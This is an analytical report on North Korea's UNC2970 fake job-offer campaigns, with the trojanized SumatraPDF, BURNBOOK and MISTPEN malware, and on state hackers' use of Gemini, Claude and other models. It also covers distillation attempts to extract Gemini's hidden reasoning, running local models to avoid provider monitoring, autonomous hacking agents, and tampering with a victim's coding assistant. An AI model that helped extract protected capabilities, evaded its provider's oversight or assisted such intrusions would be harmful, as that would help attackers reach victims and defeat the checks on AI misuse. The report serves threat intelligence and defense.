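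Like most Windows programs, SumatraPDF keeps some of its code in separate library files, which it loads as it runs. UNC2970 included the genuine main program but replaced one of the libraries with its own version, which Mandiant calls BURNBOOK. When the victim opened the document, the altered library did three things:

- It decrypted the job description and displayed it, so the victim saw what the recruiter had promised.
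- It decrypted MISTPEN and ran it in the computer's memory.
- It saved an encrypted copy of MISTPEN and set Windows to start it every day when the victim logged in.

MISTPEN is a small program that mainly downloads and runs other programs, so the operators could find out whose computer they had reached before choosing what to install. They could also make it sleep for a while or shut down. Mandiant saw the infected computer connect to a university's hijacked site on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and concluded that further programs had probably run in memory, leaving no other traces on the disk. That may be why Galli and colleagues could not describe the rest of the intrusion.

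UNC2970 changed SumatraPDF's code before sending the program to victims, so it did not need to exploit a flaw in the original. Copies from the developer were safe. Versions after 3.4.3 include measures to stop the reader from loading an altered copy of that library, but an update would not have protected victims because UNC2970 supplied version 3.3.3. Mandiant told the SumatraPDF project about the campaign only for its information.

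The group had used the same trick in 2022 with PuTTY, a remote-login program. A PDF reader suits many more victims, since executives and sales staff routinely read PDFs. The password and special reader may also have seemed less odd for a senior post than for a junior one, since a candidate might expect an arms company to be secretive about senior appointments.

Mandiant also found an older archive built around the same copy of SumatraPDF, and comparing the two shows how the group was improving its tools. The older version of MISTPEN received commands through the hijacked websites of small businesses, including a construction company in Karachi and a television installer in South Africa. The version from June 2024 used Microsoft's cloud services instead, which might attract less attention because most office computers contact Microsoft constantly. The newer library also displayed the job description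 only if the computer could reach the internet. Mandiant thought the group had added this check to hinder analysts, who often open suspicious files on isolated machines.

### The altered advert

UNC2970 copied the BAE Systems advert from a genuine vacancy, making what Galli and colleagues call "slight modifications" to the qualifications, experience and skills. They compared the two versions and published two of the changes, both deletions.

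The genuine advert required "United States Air Force or highly comparable experience". A reader without that background would probably have concluded that they were unqualified, and might have wondered why a recruiter had picked them. The operators deleted this line, which opened the job to civilians and to people who had spent their careers in other industries or countries. The deletion would also have made the advert fit a particular victim better if that person had never worked with the Air Force. To cut the line for that reason, the operators had to know the victim's career history, which many people publish on LinkedIn, and understand the advert well enough to see which line would put the victim off.

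The second deletion was "Preferred location McLean, Virginia". The preference ruled nobody out, but someone who lived far from McLean, a suburb of Washington, might have hesitated or asked the recruiter about relocation. Without that line, the job could be anywhere. To make this change, the operators needed to know, at most, roughly where the victim lived.

Mandiant thought the group had "likely" made such changes to match the victim's profile. The two deletions alone are weak evidence of that, since an operator who wanted to send the same advert to many executives might also have cut its restrictive lines. An added line that matched something unusual in the victim's career would be stronger evidence, but Galli and colleagues did not publish one. Still, the group had a record of tailoring its lures, so it probably made the changes for this victim.

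UNC2970 left the duties and technical language as BAE Systems' staff had written them, so an expert would have found nothing wrong with them. A cautious candidate who searched for the post might have found the real advert and felt reassured. Copying also spared the operators from writing their own English text. MISTPEN's status messages, which only its operators were supposed to see, include "Hi,I m just woke up!" Whoever wrote that may not have been the person who talked to victims, but weak English within the group would have been a good reason to copy text.

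No source reports that UNC2970 used AI in the 2024 case, and Galli and colleagues do not mention AI. The editing hardly required it, since anyone who reads English could copy an advert and remove two lines in a few minutes. Finding a suitable vacancy and a person to match it would have taken longer. Google later saw the group use Gemini for this part of the work, searching for information about jobs and salaries.

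### Senior posts and a nuclear lure

UNC2970 chose job descriptions for senior and managerial posts. Mandiant inferred that the group wanted confidential information that companies restrict to higher-level employees. This is plausible, although the targets may have ranked below the advertised posts. A vice presidency would tempt a manager one or two levels below it, perhaps more than it would tempt someone who was already a vice president.

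Compromising senior employees also gives UNC2970 different access from what it gained in 2022 by sending server tools to technical staff. A head of business development can probably read bids, prices and customer correspondence, but seldom has the passwords that control a company's servers. An intruder who starts from an executive's computer may get useful documents at once but still need to find an administrator's account to go further.

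Mandiant found a second archive on VirusTotal with the same structure as the BAE Systems archive, but the job description inside matched a genuine one from the nuclear energy sector. Galli and colleagues did not say who had received the archive or whether anyone had opened it. According to Pichon and Bonnefoi (2025), in *A Pain in the Mist*, the security firm Kaspersky reported that the North Korean group Lazarus had attacked nuclear organizations with a program called CookiePlus, which Kaspersky regards as a possible successor to MISTPEN.

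### Three European defense companies

Starting in late March 2025, hackers attacked three European companies, one after another, with malware that ESET associates with Operation Dream Job. One was a metal engineering company in Southeastern Europe. The others were an aircraft component manufacturer and a company ESET describes only as a defense company, both in Central Europe. At least two of the three worked on drones, one making critical components and another reportedly designing software.

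ESET published its findings on October 23. It said the usual lure in these attacks is a well-paid fake job, with a job description and a doctored PDF reader to open it. But it seems to have inferred from the malware and earlier attacks that these three cases followed the same approach. In its technical account, ESET wrote that the hackers "likely" got in by deceiving employees. Its press release, *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), used "almost certainly" instead. ESET did not publish an advert or identify a company that the recruiters claimed to represent, so outsiders cannot examine the text as Mandiant did with the BAE Systems vacancy.

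The main malware was a backdoor that ESET calls ScoringMathTea. It accepts about 40 commands and gives the attackers full control of a computer. ESET traced it back to October 2022, when someone uploaded a copy that came with a fake job offer from Airbus. ESET also found the backdoor in attacks on an Indian technology company, a Polish defense company and a British industrial automation company in 2023, and on an Italian aerospace company in September 2025. ESET concluded that employees in sensitive industries still did not know enough about suspicious job offers, despite years of publicity about them.

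ESET believes the hackers probably wanted designs and manufacturing know-how for drones, at least in part. The hackers had put the word "Drone" in the internal name of a program that installed the backdoor. One of the companies helped produce at least two drone models that Ukraine was using against Russia when North Korean soldiers were deployed on the Russian side and may have encountered them. The same company was part of the supply chain for unmanned helicopters, which North Korea was trying to develop for military use. North Korea has also copied foreign drones. Its Saetbyol-4 looks almost identical to the American RQ-4 Global Hawk and has the same number.

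The word "Drone" is the most direct of these clues because it came from the hackers themselves. But ESET did not report which files they copied, if any, and said it could "only hypothesize" about the specific information they wanted. The three companies made various kinds of military equipment, much of it in use in Ukraine, so the hackers may also have been looking for information about Western weapons more generally.

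### Whether UNC2970 attacked them

ESET attributed the attacks to Lazarus with high confidence and did not mention UNC2970. The Lazarus label covers several North Korean groups, so the attribution doesn't establish whether UNC2970 was responsible. But ESET counted the tools in Mandiant's 2024 account among Operation Dream Job's tools. In some of the 2025 cases, it found a downloader "similar to" MISTPEN, and both communicated through Microsoft's cloud.

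In August 2025, a project engineer at the Asian subsidiary of a large European manufacturer received a WhatsApp message about a job as a project manager. The engineer opened WhatsApp in a browser on a desktop computer and downloaded an archive containing a PDF, a copy of the SumatraPDF reader and an altered library. Pichon and Bonnefoi of Orange Cyberdefense, which investigated the intrusion, attributed it to UNC2970 with medium confidence, citing the job offer, the type of victim, the hijacked websites that relayed the attackers' traffic, the doctored PDF reader, and new versions of the BURNBOOK and MISTPEN malware.

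Pichon and Bonnefoi connect their case to ESET's in several ways:

- Their new version of MISTPEN overlapped with the downloader that ESET had found.
- Their version of BURNBOOK contained file names and locations that also appear in one of ESET's examples.
- Both companies list the same page on one hijacked website among the attackers' servers.

The shared page is the strongest evidence of the three, since ESET had recorded it as a control server for ScoringMathTea. Two teams could get the same malware from one developer without working together, but sharing a page on a hijacked site would require closer cooperation. The file names are weaker evidence because Orange Cyberdefense could not recover one of the files to confirm that it contained the malware ESET had seen.

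UNC2970 therefore probably carried out the attacks on the three European companies, or worked closely with whoever did. The evidence does not support a firmer conclusion, because Orange Cyberdefense had only medium confidence in its attribution and based much of it on MISTPEN, malware that Mandiant had first described in a UNC2970 case. If another North Korean group had acquired MISTPEN in the meantime, its attacks would look much the same. An Iranian group is a less likely culprit. Pichon and Bonnefoi mention ClearSky's hypothesis that some Iranian groups copy Lazarus's job offers and malware to disguise their own attacks, but neither ESET nor Orange Cyberdefense suspected that here.

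### Six hours at the manufacturer

Pichon and Bonnefoi also describe what happened after the engineer opened the file, a stage missing from Mandiant's 2024 case. The intruders worked by hand in the company's network for at least six hours without a break. They listed its users and computers, then took over an administrator's account and one used for backups, using stored, scrambled versions of the passwords instead of the passwords themselves. They used these accounts to reach several servers and tried to install MISTPEN on more machines, and eventually they ran a small program that steals information. So little data left the network during the six hours that the investigators thought most of the traffic was the attackers' commands. The intruders also deleted some of their tools, which left gaps in the reconstruction.

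The victim's real job is public in this case, unlike in the 2024 one. UNC2970 offered a project engineer a post as project manager. This was a believable next step, and the operators needed to know little more than the person's job title and employer to offer it. Pichon and Bonnefoi's table of the attackers' methods includes gathering information about the organization and identifying people's roles. They did not say how the attackers did this, and neither they nor ESET reported any use of AI. Google's account of UNC2970's Gemini searches covers the last quarter of 2025, which was after this case.

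The group targeted a project engineer, so it had not given up on technical and mid-level staff. It didn't need to, because in those six hours the intruders got from one engineer's computer to an administrator's account, the same way they might have from a vice president's computer.

### The 2026 campaign

No investigator appears to have publicly attributed a 2026 job-offer attack to UNC2970 by name. The closest candidate is a campaign that Check Point Research (2026) described on August 11 in *Shattering the Dream*. SecurityWeek's *Fresh Windows Zero-Day Exploited in North Korean Cyberattacks* reports that the campaign had been active since early 2026 and mainly targeted aerospace and aviation organizations. Paganini (2026), in *North Korean Lazarus Group Uses Windows Zero-Day in Operation Dream Job*, lists confirmed targets in France, Germany, Brazil and India. The fake recruiters contacted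 targets through direct messages or on platforms such as LinkedIn, according to SC Media's *DPRK’s Lazarus Group exploits Windows zero-day in backdoor campaign*.

One version of the attack closely resembled the June 2024 case. The victim downloaded an encrypted archive containing a genuine PDF viewer and a malicious library. The library displayed a job description from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin while it loaded MISTPEN. MISTPEN then installed ScoringMathTea, which Microsoft calls ForestTiger. The campaign combined the backdoor from Mandiant's UNC2970 case with the one from the attacks ESET reported.

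That makes UNC2970 a plausible suspect, but the uncertainty about shared tools is greater by 2026, two years after Mandiant described MISTPEN. Check Point Research's bulletin *17th August* (2026) calls the campaign only "Lazarus-linked". Paganini also attributes it to Lazarus and does not mention UNC2970.

In the other version, the hackers told victims to download a PDF viewer from websites that imitated Enveil, a real privacy technology company with no part in the campaign. The viewer checked each PDF the victim opened for a hidden marker and, if it found one, launched a backdoor called Troy. In the earlier attacks, the viewer had come in the same package as the document, which was one of their more suspicious features. A victim who distrusted programs from strangers might still have installed one from what looked like an established company's website. In at least one case, the hackers also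 sent their phishing messages from a French organization they had already broken into, so the messages came from a real and reputable sender.

In the Lockheed Martin version, the hackers exploited a flaw in Windows rather than in the PDF viewer. Microsoft learned of the flaw from Check Point on July 28 and released a fix on August 11. The hackers used it to take full control of the computer and hide from security software, but only after the victim had opened the fake job description.

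## Other misuse of Gemini in the same report

In its February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described four groups, including UNC2970, that used Gemini to research people and organizations. It linked one group's research firmly to an attack and another's loosely. It reported no attack for the other two, UNC2970 and an Iranian group.

| Group | Research with Gemini | What Google saw next |
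|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 (unattributed) | Email addresses and account credentials | Phishing against all of those accounts |
| Temp.HEX (China) | Individuals, some of them in Pakistan, and separatist organizations | A campaign that included similar targets in Pakistan |
| APT42 (Iran) | Official email addresses, possible business partners, a persona to suit a target | No attack published |
| UNC2970 (North Korea) | Companies, technical jobs and salaries | No attack published |

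### From research to attack

The clearest case is UNC6418, which used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6418 target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. The accounts are very unlikely to have matched by chance, so the searches and the phishing were almost certainly parts of one operation.

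How much Gemini helped is less certain. Google did not report whether Gemini found any of the addresses, and it is unlikely to have produced working passwords. UNC6418 could have found the addresses elsewhere or already had some of them. Google also did not say how many accounts were involved or whether anyone fell for the messages.

Google has not said who is behind UNC6418, though it connected the group's research to an attack. It linked UNC2970 to the North Korean government but described no attack in that case. Both groups are interested in defense, but Google tracks them separately and drew no connection between them.

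Temp.HEX is a Chinese group whose name resembles Temp.Hermit only because both keep Mandiant's old prefix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* lists Mustang Panda, Twill Typhoon and Earth Preta among its other names. The group used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on specific people, including targets in Pakistan, and to collect data on the operations and structure of separatist organizations in various countries.

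Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it "did not see direct targeting as a result of this research", but that Temp.HEX's campaign soon included similar targets in Pakistan. It did not explain how they were similar, and they could have been colleagues of the people Temp.HEX had looked up or people in the same line of work. The research and the attacks may have come from the same assignment, and a Chinese espionage group with an interest in Pakistan might well have attacked such people anyway. The timing is therefore much weaker evidence that the research led to the attacks than the matching accounts in UNC6418's case.

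Google also sees only the questions that a group puts to Gemini. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC5673, a Chinese cluster with "notable overlaps" with Temp.HEX, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Each of those companies would see only part of such a group's research. UNC2970 may also have used other chatbots for its profiling, but Google's passage on the group mentions only Gemini.

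APT42, the Iranian group, came closest to asking Gemini to devise a deception. It used Gemini to search for the official email addresses of specific entities and to research potential business partners for a believable reason to make contact. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and used the answer to create a persona or scenario meant to get that person to respond. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT42 also had Gemini translate local languages and explain unfamiliar phrases, and separately used it to write and debug malware.

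Google did not describe a victim of this work. But APT42 used a particular person's biography, so it had already picked someone to deceive. UNC2970 could have asked about companies, jobs and pay before it had picked anyone. The difference may also reflect the groups' methods, since APT42 needed a new pretext for each target, while UNC2970 nearly always poses as a recruiter and mainly needs a job to offer.

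A fifth group, the Chinese APT31, looked for weaknesses in computer systems instead of researching people. Google Threat Intelligence Group described APT31's activity in nearly the same words as UNC2970's, writing that it "explicitly blurs the line" between a routine security question and malicious reconnaissance. The resemblance is superficial because APT31 pretended to be a security researcher and had Gemini analyze possible attacks on specific U.S. targets. Google mentioned no false story from UNC2970 and no request that would be improper from someone else.

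### Why a link to UNC2970's attacks would be hard to find

An email address is unique, so Google can check whether one in a Gemini conversation later received a phishing message, but it can't trace a job title or salary this way. If UNC2970 sent an engineer a fake offer with a realistic salary, the figure could have come from Gemini, a genuine advert or an operator's guess. The group copied its 2024 BAE Systems offer from a real vacancy, and copying an advert that lists the pay would also give a realistic salary.

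Google may also struggle to see UNC2970's first messages. Running Gmail probably helps it notice phishing emails, although Google Threat Intelligence Group did not say how it detected UNC6418's campaign. But UNC2970 has often approached people on LinkedIn and WhatsApp, which belong to Microsoft and Meta. In those cases, Google would depend on a report from one of those companies, or on Mandiant finding the malware later in a client's network.

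For both reasons, the absence of a published attack is only weak evidence that UNC2970 did nothing with its research.

### Company hierarchies and a target's computer

Google Threat Intelligence Group gave further examples of profiling in its report of May 11, 2026, this time without naming the groups or saying which AI models they used. Some groups had models generate detailed hierarchies of departments in large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, along with the companies' relationships with outside firms. According to Google, this information lets hackers write better lures for employees who have administrative privileges or access to sensitive data.

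These requests go further than those Google attributed to UNC2970. A list of technical roles shows what kinds of people a company employs, but a hierarchy also shows who reports to whom, and so whose instructions an employee would likely follow. Knowing a company's outside relationships gives an attacker a choice of firms to impersonate. A map of a human resources department could help a fake recruiter or a criminal who wants to redirect salaries, and Google did not indicate who made the requests.

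In another case, a hacker asked Gemini for the exact make and model of a "high-value target's" computer and for photographs of the target using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that such research often comes before the development of an attack designed for that equipment. It did not report whether the hacker got an answer.

UNC2970 has used this sort of information to tie a tool to one victim's hardware and firmware. A photograph could reveal the manufacturer and perhaps the model before any contact with the victim, but not the firmware version. This resemblance is no reason to identify the unnamed hacker as UNC2970, because any capable espionage group would want to know what equipment its target uses.

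Other hackers had begun to automate reconnaissance. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to probe for weaknesses in the systems of a Japanese technology firm and what Google Threat Intelligence Group called "a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform". Such agents can choose and run a series of tools without a person directing each step. The group's agents recorded what they learned about the targets' systems and used it to decide what to examine next. UNC2970, by contrast, used Gemini to find suitable engineers and tempting salaries.

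According to Google's next report, which Gizmodo quoted in September, hackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions" over the previous quarter. By November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group had written that hackers were increasingly deploying several autonomous agents together. UNC2970's use of AI in late 2025 to search for companies and salaries was basic by comparison.

### Influence operations

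The February report also covers influence operations (which Google calls information operations) and model extraction. Google did not attribute either to UNC2970.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia had used Gemini for influence operations. It did not name North Korea among them. The operators produced political satire and propaganda for online platforms and physical media such as printed posters. They used Gemini for routine research, writing and coding, and to adapt material to local audiences.

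Google had not seen anyone circulate the material that Gemini generated for these operators, and it found no evidence that they had successfully automated their campaigns. It compared the activity to what it had reported in January 2025 and disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

Some of the material may have circulated without Google noticing, which limits the finding. Google knew what the operators had asked Gemini to make, but it still had to recognize the result in public. An operator can rewrite an article before posting it, and a poster on a wall in another country may never appear online.

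In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed the same four countries and still had not found Gemini's output in circulation, although the operators seemed to be getting better at building tools for their work. But it had found other propaganda that was probably made with AI. A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload took a genuine news video and added a montage with a false message, in a voice that closely matched the real journalist's. Google suspected voice cloning but did not say which company's software the campaign had used.

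OpenAI did find AI-assisted influence operations operating in public. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. The Iranian operators planted articles and posted comments in bulk. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) considers it still an open question whether such campaigns change anyone's mind, even though AI can increase their quantity and quality.

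Influence operations and UNC2970's kind of espionage both use fake personas, which may be one reason people confuse them. A fake journalist tries to reach as many readers as possible, while UNC2970's fake recruiter needs only one employee to open a file and prefers to keep the job offer secret from everyone else.

### Model extraction

In model extraction, someone asks an AI model many questions to train another model on the answers. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

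The developer sends the teacher a set of problems, often in one field, and saves its answers. Each problem and its answer form a training example. For each example, a training program adjusts the student's internal numbers to make the teacher's answer slightly more probable as the student's response to that problem. With enough examples, the student begins to answer new problems in the same field roughly as the teacher would. The developer never needs to see the teacher's code or internal numbers.

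The technique, known as distillation, has many legitimate uses, and Google itself sells distillation services. Google prohibits distilling Gemini without permission, and Google Threat Intelligence Group calls doing so a form of intellectual property theft. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls "theft" a somewhat loaded term and describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero.

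The largest campaign Google described aimed to extract Gemini's reasoning. Before giving a final answer, a model like Gemini writes out intermediate steps. These steps are valuable for training other models because the answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which shows very little about how to reach it. Google therefore usually gives users only a summary of the steps. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives the same reason for hiding the reasoning of OpenAI's models, explaining that someone who extracts it can more easily reproduce what the model can do.

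Google Threat Intelligence Group identified more than 100,000 prompts in this campaign, which tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Because the prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, Google inferred that the attackers wanted to copy Gemini's ability to reason in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognized the attack in real time, "lowered the risk" and protected the internal reasoning. It did not say how many of the prompts received useful answers before its systems reacted. Some of its defenses make the answers less useful for training a student model instead of blocking the prompts.

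UNC2970's profiling would stand out less in Google's records than an extraction campaign. An ordinary user might ask a few questions about an aerospace company's vacancies and pay, but would not ask 100,000 questions on unrelated subjects.

### Who was behind the extraction

Google Threat Intelligence Group blamed private companies and researchers around the world for the extraction attempts but did not name any. It had seen no direct attacks on advanced AI models during 2025 from any state-backed group or influence operation it tracks. Google's short summary for the general public, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), also attributes the extraction to "private sector entities" and calls it a type of corporate espionage. The Decoder reported that Google suspected companies and researchers of seeking a competitive edge.

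In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory lists Gemini among the targets and puts the total at millions of exchanges since late 2024, far more than a campaign of 100,000 prompts. Awareness is a weaker accusation than direction, and the agencies did not claim that Chinese intelligence officers had sent the prompts.

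Attempts to distill Gemini seem to have increased since then. In December 2026, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were rushing to distill the latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder to distill theirs. None of this involves North Korea. It also doesn't establish who sent the 100,000 prompts in Google's February report, since Google didn't give the senders' nationality.

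Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that an attacker might copy a coding model to use it without the original's safeguards. State-backed hackers might also want a copy because running it on their own computers would leave no record with Google. But UNC2970 had little need for a copied model to research salaries, and Google reported no sign that the group had tried to make one.

Some press coverage got this wrong. Shein (2026), in *Hackers Try to Clone Google's Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes*, wrote that Google had tied the extraction to actors in countries "including North Korea, Russia, and China", but Google had not done so. The mistake probably comes from the opening summary of Google's report, which discusses extraction in one paragraph and lists those three countries and Iran in the next, in connection with research, targeting and phishing.

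ITPro first wrote that state-backed groups had carried out model extraction, then contradicted itself a few paragraphs later by attributing it to private companies and researchers. It also misprinted UNC6418 as UNC6148. Paganini (2026), in *Google*, covered extraction and state-backed hackers in a single paragraph but correctly attributed the extraction to private companies and researchers.

Shein's version is the most misleading about UNC2970, even though the article doesn't mention the group. A reader who checked Google's February report to find out which North Koreans had tried to clone Gemini would probably conclude that it was UNC2970, because that is the only North Korean group Google named there.

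## North Korean use of AI models in other reports

Other North Koreans had been using AI models for at least two years when Google reported UNC2970's searches in February 2026. In January 2025, NK News reported that Google had seen at least nine North Korean groups use Gemini. The table lists, by date, the main cases that technology and security companies have published.

| Reported | Group | Task | Model | Known outcome |
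|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) | Finding defense experts, drafting phishing text | OpenAI's | Accounts closed |
| January 2025 | Unnamed | Salaries, LinkedIn jobs, cover letters | Gemini | No particular hire reported |
| February 2025 | Probable IT workers | Applications, interviews, daily work | OpenAI's | Accounts banned |
| August 2025 | IT workers | Applications, interviews, daily work | Claude | Jobs at large US companies; accounts banned |
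| November 2025 | UNC1069 | Cryptocurrency research, lures, theft code | Gemini | Account disabled |
| November 2025 | UNC4899 | Code and research on software flaws | Gemini | Accounts disabled |
| February 2026 | UNC2970 | Companies, technical jobs, salaries | Gemini | "Assets" disabled |
| May 2026 | APT45 | Testing attacks on known software flaws | Presumably Gemini | No attack reported |
| August 2026 | Kimsuky | Setting up its own AI tools | Locally run models | No attack reported |
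| October 2026 | Jade Sleet | Fake companies and recruiters | Unspecified | People in several industries approached |
| October 2026 | Onyx Sleet | More than 100 phishing lures | Unspecified | Phishing against South Korean users |
| November 2026 | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE (UNC1069) | Social engineering, then tampering with a coding assistant | Victims' Claude Code, among others | Break-ins at cryptocurrency firms |

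### Salary research in January 2025

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes the closest precedent for UNC2970's searches. A North Korean group that Google did not name used Gemini to research average salaries for specific jobs, ask about jobs on LinkedIn and draft cover letters. Google noted that anyone looking for work might ask the same things, but judged that the group was probably helping North Korean IT workers get hired by Western companies under false identities.

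A year later, Google interpreted similar salary questions from UNC2970 as preparation by fake recruiters rather than fake applicants. Both interpretations are reasonable, because Google had other evidence in each case. The cover letters in the January case suggest fake applicants, since recruiters don't write them. In the February case, UNC2970's long record of fake job offers suggests recruiters. The January case is still slightly uncertain because Google also mentioned proposals for job descriptions. These could have been bids for freelance work, which an applicant would write, or drafts of the descriptions themselves, which a fake recruiter would need.

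UNC2970 may have been one of the nine groups, but Google published nothing that connects it to the January salary research.

North Korean groups also asked Gemini about nuclear power plants in South Korea, the cyber forces of foreign militaries, past cyberattacks and malware development, according to Lazzaro. Google found that hackers from all the countries it studied mostly used Gemini to speed up their existing work.

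In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that a North Korean group had used OpenAI's models to identify experts and organizations working on defense issues in the Asia-Pacific region, and to draft text that it could use in phishing. Microsoft calls the group Emerald Sleet, and most other companies call it Kimsuky. Like UNC2970, Kimsuky was researching the defense field. But it often poses as an academic or journalist to learn what policy experts think, so it had less reason than UNC2970 to look up engineers' salaries.

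### Fake applicants and fake recruiters

North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities do the work and send much of their pay to their government. Some also steal data or extort their employers. UNC2970's attacks also rely on deceiving people about jobs, but the group poses as a recruiter rather than an applicant.

| | IT workers | UNC2970 |
|---|---|---|
| False role | Applicant | Recruiter |
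| Person to deceive | Someone who hires for the company | Someone who works for the target |
| Way into the network | The employer supplies an account and often a laptop | The victim opens a file that installs a backdoor |
| Main purpose | Wages | Espionage |
| Likely use of salary data | Choosing jobs and deciding what to ask for | Making an offer attractive and believable |

UNC2970's fake recruiter can disappear once the victim has opened the file, but a fake IT employee must attend meetings, answer colleagues and produce acceptable work for months. AI can help with all three tasks, so the IT workers have more uses for it than UNC2970's operators do.

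Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) traces the workers' use of AI back to 2024. Microsoft uses the name Jasper Sleet for much of this activity and tracks several other clusters that use similar methods. It suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that it knew the workers had created. That number is a rough guide to the size of the scheme, since one worker may run many accounts, and Microsoft did not suggest that every account involved AI.

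OpenAI and Anthropic have described how the workers used their models. OpenAI said in its February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, that it had banned accounts whose activity resembled the North Korean scheme. The users of these accounts generated résumés, cover letters and answers to interview questions, and invented people to serve as references. After getting a job, they used the models to write code and messages to colleagues, including excuses for avoiding video calls.

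Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies, although some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea had previously needed years to train such workers, and Anthropic concluded that Claude had removed this constraint. Anthropic banned the accounts.

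Some of the North Korean IT workers relied on Claude for the skills their employers were paying for. This is a bigger effect than anyone has reported for UNC2970, whose operators could already do their research without a chatbot.

Hackers linked to Contagious Interview, a North Korean campaign in which fake recruiters infect software developers' computers during sham job interviews, tried to open Claude accounts. Anthropic blocked them before they could enter any prompts, so it must have recognized them by other evidence. Google would have needed similar evidence to identify UNC2970's accounts.

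By March 2026, Jasper Sleet's fake applicants were using AI to generate lists of names that suited a particular culture and to tailor résumés to specific job postings, according to TechBriefly (2026). In 2024, UNC2970 had instead apparently edited a BAE Systems job advert to suit a particular candidate. Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI let the IT workers maintain false identities and misuse legitimate access on a large scale and at low cost.

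The workers have since moved into other occupations. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reported in August that they were using false identities, proxies (which disguise a computer's location) and laptop farms. In a laptop farm, an accomplice keeps the workers' company computers running in the country where the workers claim to live. A programmer applying for a sales job has to learn what the job involves and pays, so fake applicants may now research as many industries as fake recruiters do.

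### Excuses and deepfakes in November 2025

On November 5, 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group published findings on two North Korean groups, UNC1069 and UNC4899. The findings did not mention UNC2970, whose use of Gemini seems to have first become public in February 2026.

UNC1069 steals cryptocurrency. It used Gemini to learn about cryptocurrency and to find out where wallet applications, which hold the keys to a user's money, store their data on a computer. It also used Gemini to write lures and other messages, including Spanish-language work excuses and requests to reschedule meetings. Google thought this showed how a model could help hackers approach people whose language they don't speak well.

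UNC1069 therefore used Gemini for conversations with targets, which Google has not reported UNC2970 doing. The Spanish-language excuses are a small example, but they come later in an attack than research on jobs and pay, since someone who asks to reschedule a meeting has normally already made contact.

UNC1069 also tried to have Gemini write code to steal cryptocurrency, and to have it write fake software-update instructions that would trick people into giving up their passwords. Google disabled the account. It described this activity as an attempt and did not report that UNC1069 had stolen anything with code from Gemini.

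UNC1069 used deepfake images and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to persuade targets to install what looked like a component for the video-calling program Zoom. The download installed a backdoor. Google treated the deepfakes as distinct from the group's misuse of Gemini and did not identify the model that produced them.

UNC4899 is known for supply chain attacks, in which hackers compromise a supplier's software to reach its customers. The group used Gemini to write code, research ways to exploit software flaws and improve its tools. Google inferred from the group's questions that it was probably preparing to attack web browsers and edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet and include firewalls and routers. Google disabled the group's accounts too, and reported no attacks resulting from the research.

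Google considered most of this similar to what it had seen in January. The North Koreans were using Gemini to be more productive, but it had not given them fundamentally new abilities. UNC2970's searches, which Google reported three months later, fit the same description.

### Thousands of prompts about software flaws

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first North Korean case to involve heavy AI use. APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze software flaws and test whether sample attacks on them worked. Mandiant has used the name APT45 since 2024 for the group better known as Andariel. Google did not name the model in that passage, but it was probably Gemini, since Google could see the prompts.

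The flaws APT45 studied had CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalog, so the software's makers already knew about most of them. Attackers can still use such flaws because many companies take weeks or months to install a fix. Testing a sample attack takes skill and time, and many published ones don't work. Google concluded that APT45 was building a collection of attacks that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

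APT45 was probably automating its research. It sent thousands of repetitive prompts, which people are unlikely to have typed by hand, and Google saw clear signs of automation in this kind of work. Google did not report that UNC2970 automated its research.

Google's next report appeared on September 8. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes the report's most prominent case, in which a criminal group's AI agents stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. The statement most relevant to North Korea came from Google's John Hultquist, who told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This general assumption would include UNC2970, but it adds no evidence about what the group did after February.

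### Models on the hackers' own computers

In August 2026, the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up software for running AI models on its own machines. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) names three such programs, Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, all of which have many legitimate users.

Kimsuky had also installed a system for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. This lets the model answer from documents that weren't in its training data. For a spy agency, the collection could be thousands of stolen emails. Genians thought Kimsuky's tools could help it analyze stolen material, automate attacks and write more convincing phishing messages.

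TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reported that Kimsuky used local models to avoid monitoring. This motive is plausible, especially for a group that wanted to ask a model about stolen documents.

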